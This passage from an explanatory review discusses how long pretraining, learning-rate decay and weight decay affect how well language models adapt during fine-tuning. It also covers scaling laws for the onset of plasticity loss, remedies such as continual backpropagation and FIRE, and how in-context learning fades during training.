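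The learning rate limits how sharp a region training can settle in, as an example with a single weight x and the loss hx²/2 shows. The sharpness is h, and the slope at x is hx. One step of gradient descent, the basic training method, subtracts the slope times the learning rate η, which changes x to (1 − ηh)x. The weight moves closer to the minimum at zero if h is below 2/η, but overshoots and lands farther away if h is above that limit. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20, so at a sharpness of 25 each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1.5. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 raises the limit to 200, so training can settle in sharper regions. Moving the weight by 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.1 at a sharpness of 20, but by 1.0 at a sharpness of 200.

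In experiments with ordinary gradient descent, sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and then fluctuate around it. Rofin and colleagues caution that nobody has proved this for language models, which train on random batches of text with methods that adjust the step size for each weight.

To test the idea, they examined checkpoints from five language models. Two of these, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, had trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Their sharpness stayed flat as they trained on more tokens at the constant rate, then rose steeply once the decay began. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point, and fine-tuning began to change the model's internal representations more.

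This is strong evidence about timing, but weaker evidence that sharpness is the mechanism. Calculating the true sharpness of a large model takes too much compute, so Rofin and colleagues measured how much its predictions changed when they added Gaussian noise to the weights. Springer and colleagues had used a similar noise test to measure sensitivity, so the link between sharpness and sensitivity partly reflects the similarity of the two measurements. Rofin and colleagues checked their measure against the true sharpness in a model with 14 million parameters, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

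The learning rate during fine-tuning has the opposite effect. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each on Anthropic-HH at various learning rates. Among versions with equal loss on the fine-tuning data, those trained at higher rates had lost more general ability. Within individual training steps, doubling the step size roughly doubled the change in the model's representations but less than doubled the reduction in loss. Small steps can therefore reach the same loss with less change to the representations. At a fixed fine-tuning rate, later and sharper checkpoints behaved as though the rate were higher. The researchers advise using the smallest rate that does not harm performance on the new task.

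They describe an overtrained model as more likely to learn new features and forget old ones, whereas the title of Springer and colleagues' study suggests that such a model is harder to change through fine-tuning. Their data cannot show which description is right, because they measured how well the models fit the fine-tuning examples but not how well the models handled new requests.

### Pretraining at a constant learning rate

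If learning-rate decay makes models fragile, omitting it should improve results after fine-tuning. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters using several learning-rate schedules. One raised the rate over a short initial period and then kept it constant. The others lowered it, either gradually or in a final phase, to a tenth of its maximum or to zero. The team then fine-tuned each model on instruction data, trying a wide range of learning rates.

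Some of the models also went through mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses a smaller, carefully selected set of text. In these runs, the constant schedule kept the learning rate unchanged through pretraining and mid-training. The table compares it with the best decaying schedule on each measure. Benchmark differences are in points, and a positive difference in loss means a worse model.

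| Model and training | Validation loss before fine-tuning | Benchmark average before fine-tuning | Benchmark average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B with mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B with mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, then 500 billion in mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

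In all six comparisons, the constant schedule gave a worse model before fine-tuning and a better one afterwards. A developer who chose among these models by their scores before fine-tuning would have picked the wrong one each time. But the gains are small. In the first row, the decaying schedules differ by up to 0.9 points, so a lead of 0.3 is weak evidence by itself. The consistency across the six comparisons is more persuasive than the size of any one gain.

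Yano and colleagues also measured sharpness, using the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues instead of the largest one. Models trained with decay were two to three times as sharp. Among the 1B models, sharpness and the score after fine-tuning had a correlation of −0.709, although this was calculated from only a handful of schedules.

These experiments show that omitting the learning rate decay can help at a given token budget, including one of about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but not that it prevents catastrophic overtraining. Testing that would require pretraining models at a constant learning rate on increasing numbers of tokens and checking whether their fine-tuned versions ever start to get worse.

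### Weight decay and plasticity

Another pretraining setting, weight decay, can raise scores after fine-tuning while lowering them before it. Weight decay is separate from learning-rate decay. At each training step, it shrinks every weight by the learning rate times a coefficient λ times the weight itself. (This λ is not the penalty in the linear model.) With a learning rate of 0.0004 and the usual λ of 0.1, a weight shrinks by 0.004% per step.

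Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, compared models that differed only in λ. They used the network designs of Llama 2 and OLMo 2, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, and trained them on 20 or 140 tokens per parameter. They then fine-tuned the models on six collections of worked reasoning problems, in subjects from mathematics to medicine. Of the values they tried, these gave the best results:

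| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ for validation loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 design, 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 design, 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 design, 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 design, 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 design, 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The longer-trained OLMo model is the clearest case of a conflict between performance before and after fine-tuning. Raising its weight decay, λ, from 0.1 to 0.3 increased validation loss from 2.6088 to 2.6208, or by about 0.5%. At λ = 1.0, the loss was 2.7064, almost 4% higher than at 0.1, and average accuracy on five general benchmarks before fine-tuning fell from 61% to 56%. Yet the models trained with λ = 0.3 and λ = 1.0 both did better on the reasoning problems after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues show these gains in graphs and call them noticeable, but do not give a number for the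 average improvement. At 20 tokens per parameter, by contrast, stronger weight decay did not reduce accuracy on the general benchmarks, and raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 increased it by about a point in the three smaller models.

Stronger weight decay in pretraining still gave better results after fine-tuning when the researchers varied other settings. They pretrained OLMo models with nine combinations of λ and learning rate. In another experiment, they fine-tuned four pretrained models on two datasets with 27 combinations of settings, producing 216 fine-tuned models. The result held even when they chose the best fine-tuning settings for each model, so the models with weaker weight decay did not merely need a different learning rate.

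These results measure performance on the new task, so they are more informative about adaptability than most of the evidence on forgetting. They also resemble the earlier image experiments, in which a stronger penalty on large weights lowered pretraining accuracy but improved some transfer results. Han and colleagues changed only λ, so they can be confident that weight decay caused the improvement, but they are less sure why. In models with stronger weight decay, a simple classifier could more easily read information about topic and sentiment. These models also had simpler attention matrices, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it uses, and a smaller gap between how well they fit training text and unseen text. Any of these differences might help a model learn later, or might just accompany the real cause.

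The best λ after fine-tuning was 0.3 for the longer-trained OLMo models and 1.0 for the shorter-trained ones. Han and colleagues suggest that it might fall further with more tokens. But the two groups also followed different learning-rate schedules, which may explain part of the difference. The longer-trained group also saw only 140 tokens per parameter, far below the roughly 2,500 at which OLMo-1B began to decline.

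### The amount of training or the recipe

The best evidence that the amount of training matters comes from the small models that Springer and colleagues trained themselves. All of them finished with a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were more sensitive. If the final learning rate alone determined sensitivity, they would have been about equally sensitive.

Rofin and colleagues' results point to the training recipe, because sharpness in SmolLM3 and Apertus did not grow until the learning rate began to decay. The two findings are compatible if training on more tokens is harmful mainly while the learning rate is low. The small models followed a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate over the whole run. A longer run on this schedule spends more steps at low rates, which might give sharpness more time to rise. Neither group tested this directly. Rofin and colleagues conclude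 only that the decay, "rather than token budget alone", drives overtraining.

Limited capacity may also help explain why the amount of pretraining matters. The more closely a small network fits its pretraining text, the more of that fit it may have to give up to learn something else. But capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because lowering the learning rate during fine-tuning reduces forgetting without changing the network's capacity.

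The damage also depends on how developers move from pretraining to fine-tuning. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning of OLMo-1B checkpoints with two gentler methods. One gradually shifts the training objective from predicting general text to following instructions, and the other mixes a fixed share of pretraining data into the fine-tuning data. Both reduced the damage from overtraining, and the models still did well on the new task. In the linear model, protecting old knowledge always worsens performance on the new task, but that model covers only a penalty for moving away from the pretrained network. Mixing in pretraining data seems to offer a better compromise.

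Controlling sharpness directly may also help. Rofin and colleagues cite a study, apparently *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), in which keeping sharpness low during pretraining reduced forgetting. An intervention like this is better evidence that sharpness contributes to forgetting than a correlation between checkpoints.

Some independent evidence also suggests that long pretraining can make language models less stable. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) ran the same fine-tuning twice, with a tiny disturbance in one run, and compared the resulting weights. Longer pretraining made small image models less sensitive to the disturbance, but it could make language models, including OLMo and the older MultiBERT models, more sensitive. This is not evidence of poorer adaptation, because two runs that end with different weights may still perform equally well.

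On balance, the evidence suggests that the effect of longer pretraining depends on the training recipe. Long pretraining on a standard schedule can make a small model worse after fine-tuning, which is an absolute decline in adaptability, at least for OLMo-1B on AlpacaEval. But the decline was only 2 to 3%, and other researchers have since found several ways to reduce the underlying fragility. The result is therefore weak evidence for a general limit on how far pretraining can improve adaptability.

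This finding is even weaker as evidence against larger models. *EvoLM* (2025) cites an earlier scaling law for fine-tuning in which results depend more on model size than on the amount of pretraining data. A developer might therefore avoid overtraining by training a larger model on the same text, though every later use would take more compute. It is unknown whether size only postpones the decline, although a scaling law for the onset of plasticity loss addresses a related question. The remedies are also untested at the largest scales. Han and colleagues caution that for very large or heavily trained models, the benefit of a lower pretraining loss may outweigh that of greater plasticity. Their summary of the study, *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (2026), leaves open how the benefit of stronger weight decay changes in much larger models.

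## Plasticity loss and model size

Plasticity loss is the decline in a network's ability to learn from new data as training continues. Unlike forgetting, it can affect a network that still does well on everything it learned before. Experiments on small language models suggest that larger networks lose plasticity later, so choosing a bigger model might help a developer avoid the harm of long training. It is uncertain how much later the loss would begin in commercial-size models, because every estimate extrapolates far beyond the networks researchers have tested.

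### Early evidence from image networks

Psychologists described plasticity loss in artificial neural networks around 2000. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed that it also affects modern networks. They turned ImageNet into a long series of tasks, each requiring a network to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network (one with no hidden layers), and some did worse. The tasks were all equally hard, so the networks must have become worse at learning.

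Earlier training can help a network learn at first but hinder it later. In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, adding five classes at a time. The network kept training on the old classes, so forgetting played little part. They compared it with networks trained from scratch on the same classes. The continually trained network was more accurate at first, but it began to lose ground after 40 classes and ended up 5% less accurate.

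Dohare and colleagues also varied network size, using images of handwritten digits whose pixels they scrambled in a new way for each task. Networks with 100 units per layer lost the most plasticity over 150 tasks, but even those with 10,000 units lost some. This suggested that increasing size reduces plasticity loss without eliminating it, though the experiment tested only simple networks on an artificial task. They considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive at the time.

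### Eight languages and a Vietnamese test

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), of the AI company Zyphra, did such a study on smaller language models. They trained transformers of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters. These counts exclude the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary and makes up most of a very small model.

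Each model learned to predict text in English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, with 5 billion tokens per language. The researchers call training on one language a task and a round of all eight a cycle. They repeated the cycle up to 48 times.

At the end of each cycle, they copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and then discarded it, so Vietnamese was new to the model at every test. Vietnamese belongs to a different language family from the other eight languages, which limits how much training on them can help the model learn it. In each test, the team measured the loss on unseen Vietnamese text every 95 training steps and calculated the area under the loss curve. This area is in effect the average loss over the run, so a copy that learns quickly has a smaller area than one that reaches the same final loss slowly.

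In most models, the area first shrank over the cycles and then grew. Larger models benefited more from the other languages at first, with the area shrinking by 0.5% in the model with 53 million parameters and by more than 1.5% in the one with 314 million. Larger models also began to decline later. The two smallest began to decline immediately after the first cycle, and the model with 83 million parameters only after the seventh. All eight eventually declined.

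The area reflects both how much the earlier languages help with Vietnamese and how well the network can still learn. It begins to decline when growing damage to this ability outweighs any further help, much as in the noisy networks of Springer and colleagues. A larger model may therefore decline later because it stays plastic longer, because the other languages help it more, or both, and this measure cannot separate the two effects.

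A model whose ability to adapt has begun to decline can still adapt better than it did early in training. The 27-million-parameter model learned Vietnamese best after about 80 billion tokens of training, but its performance did not fall below its level after the first cycle until about 320 billion tokens.

### A scaling law for the onset of decline

To date the onset more precisely, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues added Vietnamese tests within the cycles. This created a new problem, because the language a model had just learned affected the result. In the smallest model, the area was 3.03 after English and 3.08 after Russian. That difference of 1.7% is about as large as the whole improvement in the largest model. The team therefore tested only after Chinese, German and Russian, which had similar effects, averaged every three consecutive results and took the lowest average as the onset. The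 law they fitted is

T = 1.3 × 10^−5 × P^0.8269,

where P is the number of parameters outside the embedding table and T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline begins. The last column of the table applies this law to each model.

| Parameters | Observed onset, in tasks | Training tokens at onset | Onset according to the law, in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 30 billion | 4 |
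| 12 million | 6 | 30 billion | 9 |
| 27 million | 16 | 80 billion | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 90 billion | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 270 billion | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 270 billion | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 310 billion | 56 |
| 314 million | 118 | 590 billion | 138 |

Because the exponent is below 1, the onset grows more slowly than the model. Doubling the parameters delays the onset by a factor of 2^0.8269, or about 1.77, and a tenfold increase delays it by a factor of 6.7. The researchers conclude that making models larger has diminishing returns for preventing plasticity loss.

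How much this matters depends on how much training data developers add as models grow. By the law, the decline begins at about 1,800 tokens per parameter in a model with 1 billion parameters and about 860 in one with 70 billion. If developers kept the ratio constant, each larger model would therefore finish training closer to the point where its decline begins. No model of realistic size would reach that point at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, but at 1,040, the median in Huang and colleagues' survey, models with about 24 billion parameters or more would.

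It is not certain even that onset grows more slowly than model size. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10 and is less than two standard errors below 1, the value at which onset would grow in proportion to size. The points also scatter widely. Onset triples between 39 and 53 million parameters, then stays the same up to 83 million.

The larger models also trained at lower learning rates, from 0.003 for the smallest to 0.001 for the largest. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues chose these rates because they gave the lowest loss in short runs on English. But lower learning rates might themselves delay the decline, in which case the exponent reflects learning rate as well as size. The team also did not tune the learning rate for each checkpoint, so later checkpoints might have learned Vietnamese better at a different rate.

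### Predictions for larger models

The law predicts that the decline begins after 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with 1 billion parameters, and after about 9 trillion tokens for one with 7 billion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compare these predictions with the fine-tuning results of Springer and colleagues, who saw declines in OLMo-1B after about 2.5 trillion tokens but none in a 7B model trained on up to 3 trillion. Both results fit the law, but the second is weak support because any law that puts the onset for a 7B model above 3 trillion tokens would also fit it.

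For a model with 70 billion parameters, the same formula predicts that the decline begins at about 60 trillion tokens. For 8 billion parameters, it predicts an onset at about 10 trillion, or slightly less without the embedding table. Meta reported training Llama-3-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which is about one and a half times the predicted onset. A 70B model trained on the same data would have reached only a quarter of its predicted onset. These rough comparisons are calculated from the formula, and Llama's checkpoints have not gone through the Vietnamese test.

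The largest model used to fit the law had 314 million parameters, so the prediction for 70 billion extrapolates by a factor of more than 200. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also fitted three other formulas to the same eight points. One, in which the onset rises exponentially with size, failed badly when they left out one model at a time and predicted its onset from the rest. The table compares the law's predictions with those of the remaining two formulas, all calculated from the published coefficients.

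| Assumed relation between onset and size | Typical error for a model left out of the fit | Onset at 1B | Onset at 7B | Onset at 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law (the published law) | 18 tasks | 1.8 trillion tokens | 9.0 trillion | 60 trillion |
| Straight line | 31 tasks | 1.9 trillion | 12.6 trillion | 126 trillion |
| Logarithm of size | 25 tasks | 0.6 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 1.2 trillion |

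The power law had the smallest error, but the straight line fitted almost as well within the tested range. Its R² (the share of the variation that a formula accounts for) was 0.891, compared with 0.897 for the power law. At 70 billion parameters, the three formulas' predictions differ by a factor of about 100. The OLMo results make the logarithmic formula unlikely, because it implies that a 7B model should decline after less than 1 trillion tokens, but they cannot distinguish between the power law and the straight line.

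The law also describes only one training recipe, and its constants could be quite different under another. The models trained at a constant learning rate, with a short increase at the start of each task, and with the usual weight decay of 0.1. Learning-rate decay might make plasticity loss begin earlier, and stronger weight decay might delay it.

Zyphra accepts in *Plasticity Loss in Continual Learning*, its summary of the study, that plasticity loss may take a surprisingly long time to set in for extremely large models. Its main concern is an endless stream of new data, because any finite delay would eventually run out. For a fixed amount of data, a developer can avoid the measurable decline by using a large enough network, which requires more computation.

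### Decline without a change of language

Sudden changes of language are unusual in ordinary pretraining, where a model sees a mixture of text throughout. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues therefore also trained their models with 5, 12 and 27 million parameters on all eight languages mixed together, and ran the Vietnamese test after every 5 billion tokens. As before, all three models eventually learned Vietnamese less well, and the smallest declined first.

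The decline seemed slower with mixed languages than with separate ones. The model with 27 million parameters took 475 billion tokens to do worse than at its first test, compared with 320 billion with separate languages. But the first test with mixed languages came after only 5 billion tokens, when the model still had much to learn, whereas the first cycle of separate languages took 40 billion. The earlier result was easier to beat, which could account for some of the apparent delay.

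This experiment is relevant to the dispute over catastrophic overtraining because the models became slower to learn even though the learning rate stayed constant after its initial increase. Learning-rate decay therefore cannot be the only cause of a decline in adaptability, though it could still be the main cause of forgetting, which Rofin and colleagues mostly measured. The mixed-language result shows that plasticity loss can occur without abrupt changes in the data. However, it covers only models with up to 27 million parameters, trained on thousands of tokens per parameter, so it gives little basis for estimating when a large model would be affected.

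### Changes inside the network

Dohare and colleagues found three changes that accompany plasticity loss in image networks: the weights grow, more units stop responding to any input, and the remaining units become more alike. Each could plausibly slow learning. For instance, if a unit outputs zero for every example, training has no signal for adjusting the weights leading into it.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for similar changes in their language models. They measured the average size of the weights and counted dormant units, whose average activity was at most 1% of the average for their layer. They also measured the entropy of the attention matrix that each attention head produces, which is how widely the head spreads its attention over earlier tokens. They call a head lazy if its entropy is more than 90% of the maximum possible, meaning that it attends almost evenly to all earlier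 tokens, and collapsed if its entropy is less than 10% of the maximum, meaning that it concentrates on very few.

In the model with 53 million parameters, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant. In the model with 106 million, nearly 80% of the units in one layer became dormant. But in the model with 12 million parameters, which lost the most plasticity of the three models examined most closely, the share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle while learning continued to get worse.

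The other measures were no more consistent. In the 53-million-parameter model, the weights grew during the first seven cycles, when it was still getting better at learning Vietnamese. In the 106-million-parameter model, they shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles, when it was getting worse. The share of collapsed heads rose in the smaller model and fell in the larger one. Lazy heads increased before the decline in the 106-million-parameter model but only after it in the 12-million-parameter model, so their increase cannot be a necessary first step in the decline.

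No single measure therefore explains the decline. Several kinds of damage might combine to cause it, in a different mix in each network, or all of these changes might be side effects of a cause that nobody has measured. Treating dormant units would repair only part of the problem in the first case and none of it in the second.

### Reusing overtrained models

Developers often continue training an existing model instead of starting again, either to teach it a new field or to make it larger. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured how the benefit of this second stage of training depends on the length of the first. They ran more than 450 experiments with models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters. After a first stage on general web text, they trained some models on code or mathematics. They enlarged others to at least twice their size, usually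 by stacking copies of the existing layers, and continued training them on the same kind of web text.

The loss after the second stage followed

L = A × D₁^−α₁ × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E,

where D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of tokens in the first and second stages, E is the floor, and A and the three α values are positive constants. The first power of D₁ describes the head start, because longer pretraining lowers the loss at which the second stage begins. The exponent of D₂ describes how fast the loss then falls. As D₁ grows, the term α₃ log D₁ brings that exponent closer to zero, so each additional token in the second stage helps less.

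Liew and Kato's coefficients, fitted across all model sizes, indicate how large the effect is. For code, α₂ is 0.126 and α₃ is 0.001. For stacking, they are 0.119 and 0.003. The table lists the reduction in the data-dependent part of the loss, calculated from these values, when second-stage data increases tenfold. The results are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded.

| First-stage tokens | Reduction when continuing on code | Reduction when stacking layers |
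|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 21.5% | 12.3% |
| 10 billion | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| 100 billion | 20.7% | 9.4% |

The effect is clear for enlarged models but slight for code, which is the better test of adaptability because the data are new. It persisted when the researchers continued from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate began to fall, and when they mixed 25% of the original data into the second stage.

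Longer pretraining can still give a better final model even when it weakens the benefit of second-stage data. In the formula, more pretraining raises the final loss only if α₃ log D₂ exceeds α₁, meaning that the slower learning in the second stage outweighs the head start from pretraining. For stacking, α₁ is 0.087 and α₃ is rounded to 0.003, which puts this crossover at about 4 trillion second-stage tokens. But any α₃ between 0.0025 and 0.0035 rounds to 0.003, so the crossover could be anywhere from about 60 billion to more than 1,000 trillion tokens. The formula is therefore of little use for predicting when longer pretraining becomes harmful.

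Liew and Kato looked for the crossover but found no clear evidence of it. They enlarged a model from 0.5 billion to 1 billion parameters after either 9 or 74 billion tokens of pretraining. After 148 billion second-stage tokens, the version with more pretraining had a loss 0.008 lower. After 258 billion, the gap had narrowed, as the formula implies, but that version's loss was still 0.004 lower. In a much smaller model trained on far more tokens per parameter, the differences were too small to distinguish from random variation.

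These results support the mildest of the three claims about diminishing returns, that the benefit of new data shrinks as pretraining gets longer. The shrinkage appears at far fewer tokens per parameter than in the Zyphra experiments, but the results do not show an absolute decline. The fitted curves imply that a model trained from scratch eventually overtakes one enlarged from an overtrained base, which gives developers a reason to consider starting again.

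The search for a mechanism was again inconclusive. Gradients, which determine the direction and size of weight changes, were larger in the second stage after a longer first stage. Liew and Kato take this to mean that overtrained weights lie in a steep region where further training is difficult. They saw no clear trend in the size of the weights and only a rough trend in the sharpness of the loss.

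### Reinitializing parts of the network

A newly initialized network learns well, so one remedy is to return part of a trained network to something like its initial state. Dohare and colleagues' method, continual backpropagation, adds one step to ordinary training. It scores each unit by a running average of the size of the unit's output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. A low score means the unit has little influence on the next layer. At regular intervals, the method replaces the lowest-scoring unit with one that has random input weights and output weights of zero. The zeros keep the new unit from disturbing what the network already does, and a waiting period protects it from immediate replacement.

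The method changes the network very gradually. On CIFAR-100, it replaced about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 training steps, which was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. Shrink and Perturb, an older method that shrinks all the weights and adds a little random noise, only reduced the loss of plasticity.

Related methods differ in how they choose what to reset. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2024) addresses a weakness of fixed inactivity thresholds. Some units normally respond to few inputs, so a long period of inactivity is weaker evidence that they have stopped working than it would be for units that usually respond often. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) introduces a gentler approach called L2 Init, which adds a training penalty for the distance between each weight and its initial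 value and resets nothing outright. Weights that contribute little drift back towards their initial values, not towards zero as with ordinary weight decay.

Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, tried to restore plasticity while changing the weights as little as possible. (This is not the Han team that studied weight decay.) A weight matrix stretches its input by different factors, called singular values, in different directions. After long training, some may be large and others close to zero, so signals along some directions nearly vanish. FIRE keeps the directions but moves all the singular values towards 1, which gives the closest matrix to the original that stretches every direction equally.

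Calculating this matrix exactly takes a lot of computation, so FIRE uses a faster, iterative approximation. It first scales the matrix so that no factor s exceeds 1, then repeatedly replaces each s with 1.5s − 0.5s³. Starting from 0.5, the first three steps give 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98. The team usually found five steps sufficient, although five steps would raise a factor of 0.01 to only about 0.08.

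FIRE was tested on a language model with 0.1 billion parameters, trained first on Wikipedia text and then on a mixture of Wikipedia and other web text. Without any intervention, longer training in the first stage led to a higher loss in the second. With FIRE, the model did well even after the longest first stage. Resetting the whole network was worse than leaving it alone, so in this model losing the knowledge in the old weights did more harm than the loss of plasticity. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, however, a fresh network eventually did better than the continually trained one.

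Han, Park and colleagues used only small language models and left larger ones to future work. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cho and colleagues that tested a method for preserving plasticity in models with more than 1 billion parameters, but on only eight tasks. That may be too few for plasticity loss to appear even without the method. In the Zyphra experiments, models with 53 million parameters or more lost plasticity only after more than 50 tasks.

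If the Zyphra law holds, a convincing test of a remedy would take a lot of compute, because researchers would have to train a model past the expected onset of plasticity loss both with and without the remedy. At 1 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens, each run would take about 10^22 operations, based on the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. At 7 billion parameters, each run would take about 35 times as many.

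## Learning from examples and documents in the prompt

Overtraining and plasticity loss affect how well a model learns when its weights change. A model can also learn a task or new facts from its prompt while its weights stay the same. This is called in-context learning. Making a language model smaller seems to damage its memory for facts well before it damages simple in-context learning, so extra parameters may improve a model's knowledge more than its ability to learn from a prompt. But leading models did badly on CL-bench, a 2026 test of learning complicated new material from a prompt, and their training seems to be at least part of the reason.

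### Which abilities a smaller model loses first

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, reduced model size in two ways. They pruned models by removing a chosen share of the weights and adjusting the rest to keep each layer's output as close as possible to the original. The main pruning tests used four models with 13 to 33 billion parameters. They also replaced models with smaller ones from the same family.

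The tasks differed in how much they relied on stored facts. In closed-book tests, the models answered trivia questions from memory. In open-book tests, the prompt also contained a text with the answer. A third test supplied a text with a made-up answer that contradicted the real one, so the models could not rely on memory. In the last group, the prompt listed 32 examples, each with four whole numbers and a class label. The models had to work out the rule behind the labels and apply it to a new case. The rules were random, so the models could not have memorized them.

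The table lists how much of the network the researchers could prune before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

| Task | Where the model can find the answer | Share of weights pruned |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed book | Memory | 30% |
| WebQuestions, closed book | Memory | 40% |
| TriviaQA, open book | Memory or prompt | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions, open book | Memory or prompt | 60% |
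| DisentQA, made-up answers | Prompt | 70% |
| Linear rule | Prompt | 60% |
| Rule from a small neural network | Prompt | 60% |
| Decision tree | Prompt | 70% |

Separately trained models gave similar results. In the OPT family, where every model trained on the same number of tokens, closed-book accuracy was more than 5% lower with 13 billion parameters than with 30 billion. But when the prompt contained the answer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters stayed within 5% of the largest model's accuracy.

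Jin and colleagues suggest an explanation. Knowing who wrote one novel does not help a model recall who wrote another, so storing twice as many independent facts should take about twice as many parameters. But a single procedure for fitting a rule to examples can work for any number of prompts, and may need only a small set of parameters. If so, parameters beyond that set mainly store knowledge, and scores on knowledge-heavy benchmarks could rise faster with model size than the ability to learn from a prompt.

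More parameters let a model store more knowledge, but how much it learns also depends on how much text it is trained on. Chinchilla, which is smaller than Gopher but was trained on more text, answered more trivia questions from memory.

The 5% threshold also makes rule learning seem more robust than it is. Guessing gives 50% accuracy when there are two classes, so a model that falls from 60% to 57% stays within the threshold but loses 30% of its advantage over guessing. The test with made-up answers is better evidence because guessing hardly helps, but it mostly requires copying from a text. The experiments therefore suggest that modest models can do simple in-context learning, but they don't show how harder kinds depend on size.

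Other research found a larger role for model size. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) cites 2023 work by Wei and colleagues, in which larger models were better at following examples in the prompt whose labels contradicted what the models had learned before. This does not necessarily conflict with Jin and colleagues' results, because working out a reversed labelling from examples is harder than copying a made-up answer from a text.

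### How in-context learning can fade

Longer training can weaken in-context learning, at least in small artificial experiments. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to label pictures of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight labelled pictures followed by one without a label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the unlabelled picture, so a model could find a match and copy its label. But each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorize the labels instead.

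To find out which strategy a model used, Singh and colleagues replaced the familiar labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random in each prompt, so that memorized labels were useless. They ran most of their experiments for 50 million training steps, whereas an earlier study with the same setup had stopped after 500,000, before in-context learning peaked. Accuracy on the relabelled characters rose and later fell while the training loss kept improving, so the loss alone would not have revealed the decline.

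Both strategies can solve the training task, so it is not obvious why one should replace the other. Singh and colleagues suggest that matching by attention always gives some weight to the wrong examples, which leaves some probability on wrong labels. Memorized labels can eventually produce more confident answers, which training favors because they lower the loss. The two strategies may also compete for space in the vectors that carry information between layers.

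Two results support the idea that memorization and in-context learning compete for space. In-context learning reached a higher peak and faded more slowly in networks with wider vectors, whereas adding layers had no consistent effect. When the researchers then trained networks on data that only one of the two strategies could solve, greater width consistently improved memorization but not in-context learning. This fits Jin and colleagues' view that extra parameters mainly add storage. More room for memorized answers may also leave in-context learning undisturbed for longer.

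Singh and colleagues delayed the fading by using more characters or by making some moderately more common than others. Ordinary language also has a large vocabulary with very uneven word frequencies, which may be why researchers had not reported such fading in large language models. Penalizing large weights prevented the fading entirely for as long as they trained the models, but those models memorized very little. A similar pressure towards small weights also preserved the ability to learn in Han and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

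The 2025 study examined the process in two-layer transformers. During the in-context phase, the first layer attached information about each picture to the label after it, and the second looked for the label whose picture matched the unlabelled one. Later, the first layer stopped passing on this information, and the second looked for the label the model had memorized for that picture. The model still needed to find this label in the prompt, so its final strategy combined memory and context.

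The second layer barely changed during the switch. When the researchers put its final weights into earlier versions of the network, those versions behaved almost as before. The two strategies therefore share this layer, even though they compete. The slow growth of the final strategy also helps in-context learning appear in the first place.

This later work also found that in-context learning did not fade when the prompt contained the same picture as the one to be labelled, rather than another drawing of the same character. An identical picture is easier to match, which fits the earlier suggestion that inexact matching gives memory its advantage. Whether in-context learning fades with long training therefore depends on the data and the training settings. Neither study tested for fading in a large language model.

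### CL-bench

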